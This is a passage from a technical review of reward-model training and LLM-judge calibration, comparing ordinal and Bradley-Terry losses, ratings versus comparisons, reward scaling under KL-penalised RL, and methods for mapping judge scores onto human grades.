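| Soft label | 72.2 | 69.4 | 80.7 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 84.3 | 77.9 | 76.8 | 80.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 63.8 |
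| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 80.9 | 76.7 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 68.5 | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold | 82.0 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 75.3 | 60.7 |

The symmetric ordered logit has the highest mean on both benchmarks. It comes first in three of six settings on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. It leads the scaled loss by 1.7 points on RewardBench and the margin loss by 1.0 point on RM-Bench. The other two ordinal losses do no better on average than the margin loss, so the results don't support the broader claim that ordinal methods consistently match or beat the alternatives.

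Differences of this size may be due to chance, since every model used the same single random seed. In a separate experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved between 25% and 100% of the HelpSteer2 training labels up or down by one grade at random and retrained the Llama model. RewardBench accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with the original labels, and they describe these differences as not meaningful. By that standard, the symmetric model's average lead isn't meaningful either, though its consistency across two benchmarks is some evidence of a real advantage.

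They interpret the same experiment as evidence that learned thresholds absorb raters' systematic biases. But the labels moved up or down with equal probability, so there was no systematic bias to absorb. Moving every label added noise to the strength of each preference without reversing its direction, and accuracy was 84.6%. Either the model recovers the strength by averaging over many pairs, or the strength contributes little to picking the better response on RewardBench.

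Replacing labels with random grades lowered accuracy more, to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them.

The main comparison also leaves out plain Bradley-Terry, so it can't show whether using the grades is better than ignoring them. Afsharrad and colleagues make that comparison only for Llama trained on HelpSteer2, where plain Bradley-Terry misranked 433 RewardBench pairs and the symmetric ordered logit misranked 282. The improvement is large, but the counts are hard to reconcile with the main results. If they cover all of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, 282 errors would mean an accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 84.3% in the table. RewardBench averages over categories of different sizes, which may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it.

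They put more weight on the size of the errors. When plain Bradley-Terry ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.83 higher on average. The ordered logit scored it 0.50 higher, an 87% smaller error. They conclude that the ordered logit makes less confident mistakes and would be safer for reinforcement learning. But the two models' rewards may not be on the same scale. The penalty on thresholds holds down the ordered logit's rewards, while nothing comparable limits the Bradley-Terry model's. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry rewards by 7.6 would produce the same 87% reduction without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would divide each model's average error by its average gap on the pairs it ranks correctly.

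### Predicting the grade itself

An ordered logit can also predict which grade raters will give. Afsharrad and colleagues report that, on the HelpSteer3 validation set, theirs predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, the model was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one grade 72.5% of the time, compared with 60.2% and 95.7% on its training pairs. The gap between training and test results suggests that it had partly memorised the grades.

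They use the HelpSteer2 test to argue that a model must learn its thresholds together with its rewards. For comparison, they took margin, scaled and soft-label models that were already trained, froze their rewards and then fitted thresholds. The last row below is a baseline that always predicts 0. Its values are estimated from the distribution of grades that Wang and colleagues report for the whole dataset.

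| Method | Mean error in grades | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, thresholds added later | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds added later | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Always predicting 0 | about 1.4 | about 22% | about 55% |

The ordered logit beats the constant guess, so it has learned something about the strength of preferences. The other three models do worse than the constant guess on every measure, which suggests a problem with how their thresholds were fitted. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted them on the same pairs used to train the reward models. A model's reward gaps are usually wider and more accurate on its training pairs, so thresholds that suit those pairs can be badly placed for new ones.

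The test therefore doesn't rule out adding thresholds later. After training a reward model, a developer could fit the six thresholds, or three symmetric ones, to a few hundred graded pairs held out from training.

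## Choosing between ratings and comparisons

Before hiring raters, a developer must decide whether to ask them for ratings of single responses, comparisons between responses, or both. Comparing existing reward models helps little with this choice, because their training data differ in prompts, responses and raters as well as in format. A fair test needs both ratings and comparisons of the same responses.

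### One set of responses, judged both ways

Wang and colleagues compared reward models trained on ratings with reward models trained on comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference. Their raters graded two responses separately, then chose the better one and said how much better it was. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of judgement, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and scored the results on RewardBench. Its Chat pairs set a good response against a bad one, and its Chat-Hard pairs set a great response against a good one.

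| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry on comparisons | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry on pairs made from ratings | 92.9 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.6 |

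The paper's text swaps the first two overall scores, but regression scores 93.0 in both the results table and a later experiment. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the raters recorded, including preference strength.

A gap of 0.3 points is too small to show which method is better, because with 2,985 pairs the standard error of a single score is about half a point. The team also tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench itself, and reported the best result.

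The ratings and preferences weren't independent either. A rater who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. The final preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings, so the test mostly compares two records of the same opinions. Raters who only made comparisons might have judged differently.

Still, each format picked up some differences that the other missed. About 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, and in 45.5% of those (about 12% of all pairs), the raters consistently preferred one response. In another 7% of all pairs, the helpfulness ratings differed but the final preference was 0.

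This may explain why training on ratings and then on comparisons gave the best score in the table. A second stage on pairs made from the old ratings gave no improvement, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The order also mattered. Regression after Bradley-Terry training reached only 92.2, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the rewards starting far outside the range of the ratings.

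The size of the gain is uncertain. After submitting the paper, the team learned that 42 of their roughly 10,000 prompts shared a phrase of at least seven words with a RewardBench prompt. Without those prompts, the two-stage model scored 93.3 instead of 93.7. If removing 0.4% of the prompts can change the score by 0.4 points, a 0.7-point gain over regression is weak evidence that the two-stage model is better.

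The case for collecting comparisons is stronger for direct preference optimisation, which needs pairs. The team trained one language model on the comparisons and another on pairs made from the helpfulness ratings. The model trained on comparisons scored 52.8 on Arena Hard and the one trained on ratings scored 47.7, with 95% intervals of about ±3 points. On AlpacaEval, they scored 40.4 and 32.6, with standard errors of about 1.5. The model trained on ratings did worse on both benchmarks than the Llama model it started from, which scored 55.7 and 38.1.

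### Forty smaller models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used the same two datasets and found a very different result. They trained 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, once by regression on the ratings and once with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. Regression did better for 37 of the 40. Averaging their published RewardBench scores by model size gives:

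| Parameters | Models | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 16.9 |
| Over 6 billion | 21 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16.3 |
| All | 40 | 75.6 | 62.6 | 13.1 |

The regression models trained on far more data than the Bradley-Terry models. They made two passes over about 20,000 responses, each graded on five attributes. The Bradley-Terry models made one pass over fewer than 7,000 pairs, since the dataset leaves out ties, and used only the direction of each preference. Ahrabian and colleagues also used held-out comparisons to choose the weights that combine the regression models' five outputs into one reward, so regression benefited from both ratings and comparisons.

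Binary labels alone can't explain a 13-point gap. In the 70-billion-parameter test, ignoring the strength of preferences lowered the Bradley-Terry model's score by 1.2 points, and that test also left out ties.

A more likely explanation is that many of the Bradley-Terry runs failed. On Chat, the easiest category, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon3 model scored 96.6 with regression but 50.6 with Bradley-Terry, close to the 50 expected from guessing. Fourteen of the 40 Bradley-Terry models scored below 60 overall. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss.

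Other experiments show that small models can learn from comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral models in this study scored between 54 and 58 with Bradley-Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues' Mistral models scored 69 to 80 with graded losses on HelpSteer2 comparisons. Liu and colleagues' one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 76.7 with binary labels, but it was trained on far more pairs and the labels were simulated.

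Ahrabian and colleagues also argue that the gap is much smaller for stronger models, and that this fits the near-tie at 70 billion parameters, but their scores don't show such a trend. The gap is smallest for the smallest models, where both methods do poorly, and largest for the biggest model, Falcon3-10B, at 28.2 points. Gemma-2-9B, one of their two examples of a strong model with a small gap, has an above-average gap of 15.8 points.

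The study is better evidence about training than about how much information ratings and comparisons contain. With a few thousand pairs and a small model, Bradley-Terry training is easy to get wrong, and it is safer to start with regression. In the 70-billion-parameter test, initializing plain Bradley-Terry training from the regression model also improved its results.

### Classifying winners and losers

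Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tested a simpler use of binary comparisons. They split each pair, labeled the preferred response "won" and the other "lost", and trained an ordinary classifier on the separate responses, without information about which two had been compared. The reward is the classifier's log-odds that a response won.

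This makes a response's reward depend on which response it was compared with. Suppose the true rewards of two responses are 5 and 4 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response wins 73% of the time on both prompts. A classifier that fits these results perfectly gives the better response in each pair a reward of 1 and the worse one a reward of −1. It orders both pairs correctly, but it doubles the gap within each pair and scores the response with a true reward of 1 above the one with a true reward of 4.

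Sun and colleagues trained small networks on fixed embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model produces to represent a prompt and response. They also trained a classifier based on decision trees. An existing reward model supplied the preferences, with errors that were more common when two responses had closer rewards. To test each new reward model, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses and measured how much this raised the reward assigned by the existing model.

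The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry across six language models and two datasets, and their results fell less as label errors increased. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

The classifiers' win is surprising because the simulated preferences followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. But the test depends only on which of the 500 responses gets the highest score, so the classifiers aren't penalized for getting the gaps between scores wrong. The experiment also doesn't include human disagreement, such as one group of raters preferring short answers and another preferring long ones.

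A classifier can also read both responses together and predict which is better. Wang and colleagues trained such a model on HelpSteer2-Preference, and it scored 90.0 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on the same direction-only labels. They suspect that the classifier's task is harder because it has to evaluate both responses and then compare them.

### Which judgements are more reliable

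*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer et al., 2018) tested the common assumption that comparing two responses is easier than grading one. Raters either graded machine translations on a five-point scale or chose between two of them.

Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that five-point ratings and comparisons were about equally reliable, but that reward models learned more easily from the ratings and generalised better. The ratings also worked better for reinforcement learning. Learning from a small set of human judgements improved translations by more than one point of BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference.

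A later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), gives the agreement figures and treats them as a clear advantage for ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51 for the ratings and 0.39 for the comparisons. The researchers calculated both figures after filtering, but they removed raters who were inconsistent with themselves from the ratings, and items on which judgements varied widely from the comparisons.

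Alpha depends on how much the items differ as well as on rater error, so a higher alpha doesn't necessarily mean that raters make fewer errors. Suppose a grade is the sum of three independent parts: how easy the source sentence is to translate (variance 1), how good this particular translation is (variance 0.5) and the rater's error (variance 1). Two raters' grades then correlate at 1.5/2.5 = 0.60. If the raters instead compare two translations of the same sentence, the ease of the sentence cancels out, and the true difference in quality has a variance of 1. If judging the difference directly also has an error variance of 1, the correlation is 1/2 = 0.50. Agreement is lower than for single ratings, even though judging the difference directly has half the error variance of subtracting two grades (1 rather than 2).

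Recognising that a sentence is easy to translate doesn't help a reward model choose between two translations of it. A better test would be to have several people rate both translations, take the difference between each person's two ratings, and compare how much people agree on these differences with how much they agree when they compare the translations directly.

The HelpSteer figures show how much filtering affects agreement. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. Agreement was 0.489 on the raw comparisons, 0.843 after they removed outlying judgements and disputed pairs, and 0.878 after they also removed ties. They point out that this is higher than the 0.791 for helpfulness ratings. But the rules for removing disagreement differed here too, and removing ties takes out the pairs raters found hardest, so the figures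 don't show that comparisons are more reliable.

Older survey research also doesn't clearly favour either format. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Alwin and Krosnick (1985) found that ratings and rankings described overall preferences about equally well but captured different aspects of them. McCarty and Shrum (2000) found that forced ranking separated the items more than ratings did.

### The units of a reward

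The choice of format also determines what one unit of reward means. For a regression model trained on ratings, it is one point on the rating scale. For a Bradley-Terry model, only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt are meaningful, and a difference of 1 is one unit of log-odds, so the model predicts that raters will choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That is enough for some uses, such as best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If the model has three equally likely responses and n = 2, the developer keeps the best one 56% of the time, the middle one 33% and the worst 11%. These percentages are the same whether the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 4.

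Filtering a dataset by a fixed cutoff requires a reward that means the same thing on every prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend regression for this because it predicts a grade, so a developer can keep every response predicted to score above 3. They recommend Bradley-Terry rewards only for relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses to one prompt.

Reinforcement learning uses the gaps between reward scores. Developers usually train the language model to increase its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new response probabilities are from the original ones.

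To find the best trade-off, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. Per unit of probability moved, expected reward rises by r_A − r_B. The penalty rises by β times the difference between ln(new/old) for A and ln(new/old) for B, where "new" and "old" are each response's probabilities after and before training. At the optimum these changes are equal, which gives

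new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β).

For three responses that were equally likely before training, with β = 1, the optimum is:

| Rewards | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 5, 6, 7 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |

Adding 5 to every reward changes nothing, so the unknown constant for each prompt does no harm here. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A developer who replaces a Bradley-Terry model with a classifier that doubles the gaps could therefore double β to get the same result. But no value of β makes rewards of 0, 1 and 4 equivalent to rewards of 0, 1 and 2, because the top gap is three times the bottom one in the first set and equal to it in the second.

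Treating ordinal grades as interval data affects what the language model writes. If raters use three grades and the developer codes the top one as 4 instead of 2, the order stays the same, but the trained model almost stops producing the middle response. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, a simple way to put different reward models on a similar scale, doesn't fix this because it scales every gap by the same factor.

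When rewards are in log-odds and β is 1, the trained model's odds of writing one response rather than another match the raters' odds of preferring it, provided both were equally likely before training. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, for example, the model will write A 2.7 times as often as B. Developers often use much smaller coefficients. Wang and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.005 in the two rounds of one reinforcement learning run. With β = 0.01, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by e^100 at the optimum, so training would put nearly all the probability on the best of three equally likely responses, however the grades were coded. Real responses don't start out equally likely, and training usually stops well before the optimum, so both the size of the gaps and the starting probabilities affect which responses become more common.

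### Trade-offs between prompts

A flexible enough language model could reach the optimum for each prompt separately. But when improving one kind of answer makes another kind worse, the developer has to decide which improvement matters more. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't contain enough information to decide this.

Suppose a small model can learn to avoid typos in cover letters or to avoid errors in medicine doses, but not both. Every rater prefers the letter without the typo and the answer with the correct dose. The developer would see the same choices whether correcting the dose was worth ten times as much as correcting the typo or a tenth as much, so no training method that uses only these choices can pick the more valuable skill in both cases.

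The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the more raters agree on which answer is better, the larger the difference in quality. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a letter without a typo to the same letter with one. In a second comparison, one answer gives the wrong dose of a drug. Only 40% of raters notice, and the rest choose at random, so 70% prefer the correct answer. The reward gap is 2.94 for the typo and 0.85 for the dose, so a model trained on these rewards would get more reward for correcting the typo than for correcting the dose.

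Ratings could reverse this. If the raters who notice the wrong dose give that answer a 1 and everyone else gives it a 5, its average is 3.4, while the correct answer gets a 5. The typo might lower the letter's average from 5 to 4.9. Correcting the dose would then raise the average rating by 1.6 and correcting the typo would raise it by 0.1, so the model would learn to correct the dose. This is the argument for cardinal feedback, which records how much better one response is, not just which is better.

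That conclusion depends on treating the ratings as interval data. A rater can't go below 1, so advice to take a dangerous dose and a useless poem may get the same grade. Raters also use the scale differently. If the same person rates both responses to a prompt, subtracting the grades cancels out general leniency, but a habit of using only the middle of the scale still shrinks every gap. An alpha of 0.51 also means individual ratings are noisy, although averaging over many prompts reduces random errors.

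Graded comparisons provide some of the same information. Raters who notice the wrong dose should call the correct answer "much better", so the scaled loss would give their votes three times the weight of votes that call the clean letter "slightly better". That isn't enough to reverse the order in this example. If the raters who miss the error call one answer or the other "slightly better", the weighted votes are 1.5 to 0.3 for the correct dose. The resulting gap is 1.61, still below the gap of 2.94 for the typo.

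Raters can also compare responses across prompts. If they rank both dose answers between the clean letter and the letter with the typo, the typo makes the larger difference, and if they rank both letters between the correct and wrong dose answers, the dose does. Other orders, such as correct dose, clean letter, wrong dose, letter with typo, don't show which difference is larger.

Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses to different prompts for a different reason. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often close in quality, so raters make many mistakes. In one of their calculations, raters label about 67% of pairs correctly, and doubling the spread of quality raises this to 78%. Pairing responses to different prompts increases the spread. In their simulations, reward models trained on these pairs picked better responses, with the largest gains where responses to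 the same prompt were most alike.

The simulated rater could make these comparisons easily because it had scores for all responses on a single scale. A person asked whether a cover letter is better than an answer about medicine may not know what the question means. One rater might compare how well each response does its own task, and another how much each task matters. It would be clearer to ask which of two corrections matters more, since that asks directly about the trade-off and needs no numerical grades.

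### What published reward models use

Ahrabian and colleagues call Bradley-Terry with binary preferences the most popular choice and regression less explored, although regression models such as ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had topped the RewardBench leaderboard. Newer work still varies in format. HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) uses graded comparisons with the scaled loss, while OPRM (2026) learns grades from pairs and can add quality labels on single responses.

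A developer can also collect both ratings and comparisons in one session, as HelpSteer2 did. Raters spend much of their time reading the responses and checking facts, so another question about the same pair may add little time. To reduce the influence of one answer on the other, the developer could ask half the raters to compare first and the other half to rate first, which would also show whether the order changes the judgements.

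## Getting a score from an LLM judge and mapping it to the human scale

Before an LLM judge prints a grade from 1 to 5, it computes a probability for every possible next token, including the five digits. Some developers read only the printed digit, while others also read the probabilities. Suppose a judge gives grades 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.35. The developer has to turn these probabilities into one score, then estimate what grade people would give a response with that score.

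### One distribution, three scores

The most likely grade is 5. The median is 4, because grades 1 to 3 have a total probability of 0.40 and grade 4 brings the total to 0.65. The mean is 3.3. If the judge's probabilities are right, each is the best guess under a different loss, as in reward-model training.

| Score | Chance of missing the exact grade | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
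|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (most likely) | 0.65 | 1.70 | 5.70 |
| 4 (median) | 0.75 | 1.40 | 3.30 |
| 3.3 (mean) | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.81 |

Using the judge's most likely grade ignores the order of the grades, so it treats them as categories. The median uses only their order, and the mean assumes equal steps between them. The choice can change which response wins. Suppose the judge gives a second response a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. Its mean of 3.4 beats the first response's 3.3, but its median and most likely grade are both 3, which are lower than the first response's. Counting the top grade as 6 raises the first response's mean to 3.65, which puts the first response ahead on all three measures.

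Hashemi and colleagues use the mean in LLM-Rubric because they measure squared error. They acknowledge that this treats the grades as interval data. Predicting 1.4 for a true grade of 1 is penalized as much as predicting 2.6 for a true grade of 3, which they say is not always appropriate.

The mean rarely produces ties, which helps when a developer needs to rank responses. The OPRM reward model uses the mean for this reason.

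Using all the probabilities has a smaller advantage when the aim is to predict human grades. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *QUANTILES, NOT POINTS*, corrected judges' scores with a method called quantile matching, using either the printed grade alone or all the probabilities. Both versions had a typical error of 0.53 grades and matched the human grade exactly for 55% of items. Using the probabilities brought the overall distribution of scores slightly closer to the human one.

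### Reasoning before the grade

Developers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before grading. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, warn that this biases the grade probabilities, because the judge then assigns higher probability to grades that fit the explanation it has just written.

The distribution above could arise if the judge's reasoning mentions a factual error 40% of the time, after which the judge gives grades 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The other 60% of the time, the judge misses the error and gives grades 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58. A developer who reads the probabilities after one piece of reasoning gets a mean of either 1.4 or 4.6, and either result looks more certain than it should. To get the overall mean of 3.3, the developer has to average over many pieces of reasoning.

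Maia Polo and colleagues therefore had the open models they tested explain and grade each item 50 times, and used the share of each grade as its probability. In this example, the mean of 50 samples has a standard error of 0.24, compared with 1.68 for one sample. They report that reasoning usually improves the judgements, but sampling was too expensive for the GPT models, so they asked those models for only a grade and read the probabilities directly.

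### The range of the scale

A developer also has to choose the scale the judge will use. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The researchers then compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher or more spread out.

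| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (moral judgements) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

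Li and colleagues conclude that a 0 to 5 scale gives the best agreement overall. The evidence that it beats 0 to 10 is fairly good, since it did so on five of the six benchmarks and for all six models. Its lead over 0 to 100 is much less certain. The gap is only 0.013, while an ordinary correlation of about 0.85 on 150 items has a standard error of about 0.02. It was ahead of 0 to 100 for three models, tied for one and behind for two. With only 25 items per benchmark, the exceptions for STS-B and MT-Bench may also be due to chance.

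Li and colleagues tested the effect of the numbers at the ends of the scale, not the number of grades. Raters and models could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 on the 0 to 5 scale, so the study doesn't show that six grades work better than eleven. Li and colleagues also treated the scores as real numbers throughout, and their coefficient assumes equal steps.

Rescaling a model's scores from one scale does not reproduce the scores it gives on another. After Li and colleagues rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1, a single model's scores for the MT-Bench questions had an average correlation of 0.74 across the three scales, and the figure for the small Mistral model was 0.48. A correction fitted to a judge's 0 to 10 scores may therefore not work if the developer later switches to a 0 to 5 scale.

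### What each mapping assumes

LLM judges can score too high, score too low or rarely use part of the scale. To correct this without changing the judge, a developer uses a calibration set to fit a rule that converts the judge's scores to the human scale.

The recoding test, applied separately to the judge's grades and the human ones, shows what each rule assumes.

| Mapping | How it reads the judge's grades | How it reads the human grades |
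|---|---|---|
| Linear correction | interval | interval |
| Isotonic regression | ordinal | interval |
| Quantile matching | ordinal | ordinal |
| Ordinal logistic regression | ordinal, through a latent score | ordinal |
| LLM-Rubric network | categorical | categorical in training, interval when averaged |

Linear correction fits a straight line, so it assumes that each step in the judge's score corresponds to the same number of human points. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never goes down. It uses only the order of the judge's grades, but it averages the human grades, so it still assumes that the steps between human grades are equal. Quantile matching lines up the two sets of grades by rank, without averaging.

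### Ten responses, three mappings

Suppose a judge and a person have both graded ten responses.

| Judge's grade | Human grades | Linear | Isotonic | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 2.42 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3.39 | 3.80 | 4 |
| 5 | 3, 5 | 4.37 | 4.00 | 5 |

The judge's mean grade is 3.8 and the human mean is 3.2. The least-squares line is

corrected score = −0.5 + 0.974 × judge's grade.

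The judge didn't give any response a 1, but if it later does, the line will map that grade to 0.47, which is below the bottom of the human scale.

Isotonic regression starts with the average human grade for each judge grade, which gives 2.0, 1.5, 3.8 and 4.0. The first two are in the wrong order, so it replaces both with 1.67, the average human grade of the three responses behind them. It repeats this until no score is lower than the one before it.

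To match quantiles, we find the share of the judge's grades at or below a given grade, then take the lowest human grade with at least that share of the human grades at or below it. The judge gave 30% of responses a 3 or less, and the person gave 30% a 2 or less, so 3 becomes 2. Both gave 80% a 4 or less, so 4 stays 4. The step from 3 to 4 on the judge's scale corresponds to two steps on the human scale, which a straight line can't represent.

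The mappings do well on different measures. The last column below shows the earth mover's distance, which is the average number of grades each score would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It doesn't depend on which response received which score.

| Scores | Mean (human 3.2) | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3.8 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
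| Linear | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Isotonic | 3.2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Quantile | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

We calculated these figures on the same ten responses we used to fit the mappings, so they overstate how well the mappings would work on new responses. They still show how each method fails. Isotonic regression has the smallest errors, but it compresses the top of the scale, so the judge's highest grade becomes only 4.00. Any method that averages human grades has this problem, because a judge's 5 can stay a 5 only if people also gave a 5 to every response that the judge graded 5. Here the corrected distribution is slightly further from the human one than the uncorrected one was.

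Quantile matching gets closest to the human distribution but overestimates the mean. The judge's 4s span the 30th to 80th percentiles of its grades, and the human grades in that range are a mixture of 3s and 4s. The formula uses only the 80th percentile, so all five responses become a 4. For the same reason, the judge's top grade always becomes the highest human grade in the calibration set. If the judge gave 60% of responses a 5 and people gave only 10% a 5, quantile matching would leave all of the judge's 5s unchanged.

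The same mapping can be applied to each grade in a judge's full distribution. A judge grade of 1 stays at 1, so the probabilities from the start of the section become 0.35 on grade 1, 0.05 on grade 2, 0.25 on grade 4 and 0.35 on grade 5. The distribution still has two peaks, and its mean falls from 3.3 to 3.2, although taking a mean reintroduces the assumption of equal steps between grades.

### How far a straight line can go

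Linear correction fits only two numbers, so it needs little data but soon stops improving as more is added. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared it with a small neural network that can learn a curve. The linear version was Bayesian, so it also gave a range of uncertainty for each corrected score. Its prior was that the judge was already roughly right.

| Correction | Calibration items | Mean absolute error | Correlation with reference |
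|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.738 | 0.896 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 |

The first 100 items halved the linear correction's error, and the next 1,400 didn't reduce it further. Morandi estimates that 30 to 50 items are enough to fit the line. Any remaining bias comes from curvature in the relationship between judge and human scores, which a straight line can't capture even with more data. The linear correction also can't change the correlation between the two sets of scores, because shifting and stretching all the judge's scores leaves their relative positions the same.

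Morandi recommends linear correction for 50 to 100 items and the neural network for 1,000 or more. At 100 items, though, the network had a slightly lower error, and linear correction did better only at matching the distribution. Morandi ran the network once but repeated the linear test 50 times, and the linear error had a standard deviation of 0.023, more than the gap between the two methods at 100 items.

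In this experiment, the reference scores came from GPT-4 instead of people, and Morandi simulated the judge's scores by applying a formula with a bend to them. The bend never reverses the order of the scores, so isotonic regression could probably have learned it too, but he didn't test that.

### Quantile matching against the alternatives

Subasic and colleagues compared 17 correction methods on five datasets of human ratings from 1 to 5, using four LLM judges, including GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20b. They set aside 30% of the items for testing in each combination of dataset, quality being rated and judge. The table shows medians across these combinations, and the uncorrected values are implied by the improvements they report.

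| Method | Mean absolute error | Distance between distributions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | about 0.77 | about 0.36 | about 42% |
| Linear | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile, printed grade | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile, all probabilities | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Average of nearest examples | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |

Almost any correction was much better than none, and the methods predicted individual grades about equally well. Quantile matching was clearly better at reproducing the human distribution, which it is designed to match. As in the small example, isotonic regression left the distribution of scores further from the human one than no correction did.

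The comparison also seems biased towards quantile matching. Subasic and colleagues updated quantile matching after every new item and scored it on the test items at many points, but they fitted isotonic regression only once. Their plots show each method at its best point, chosen using the test items. This favours a method that is scored many times, and could account for a gap of 0.04 in error. They also write in their conclusion that quantile matching came first in 11 of 15 combinations of dataset and measure, but in their results table it came first in seven.

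The results are more useful for deciding how much data to collect. Stopping after 200 calibration items left the typical error 5% to 6% above the lowest reached in the same run, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above. Rules for detecting when a correction had stopped improving did worse than stopping at either number.

Corrections also narrowed the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5 by 84%, to 0.023 grades averaged over all methods. But for another small model, Qwen3.5-2b, the gap with GPT-5 grew from 0.082 to 0.197, perhaps because up to 20% of its outputs caused processing errors.

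Correction didn't make the judges better at ranking responses. The median rank correlation with human grades was 0.494 both before and after. A mapping that never decreases can't reverse the judge's ordering of two responses, although it can give them the same score.

### The right distribution with the wrong scores

Quantile matching uses a list of human grades and a list of judge grades, and ignores which grades belong to the same response. Suppose the person in the ten-response example had given the same grades in the reverse order, with a 5 for the response the judge graded 2, and a 2 and a 1 for the two responses the judge graded 5. Each list would still contain the same grades, so the mapping and the distance of 0.30 between the distributions would not change, but the mean absolute error would rise from 0.70 to 2.10.

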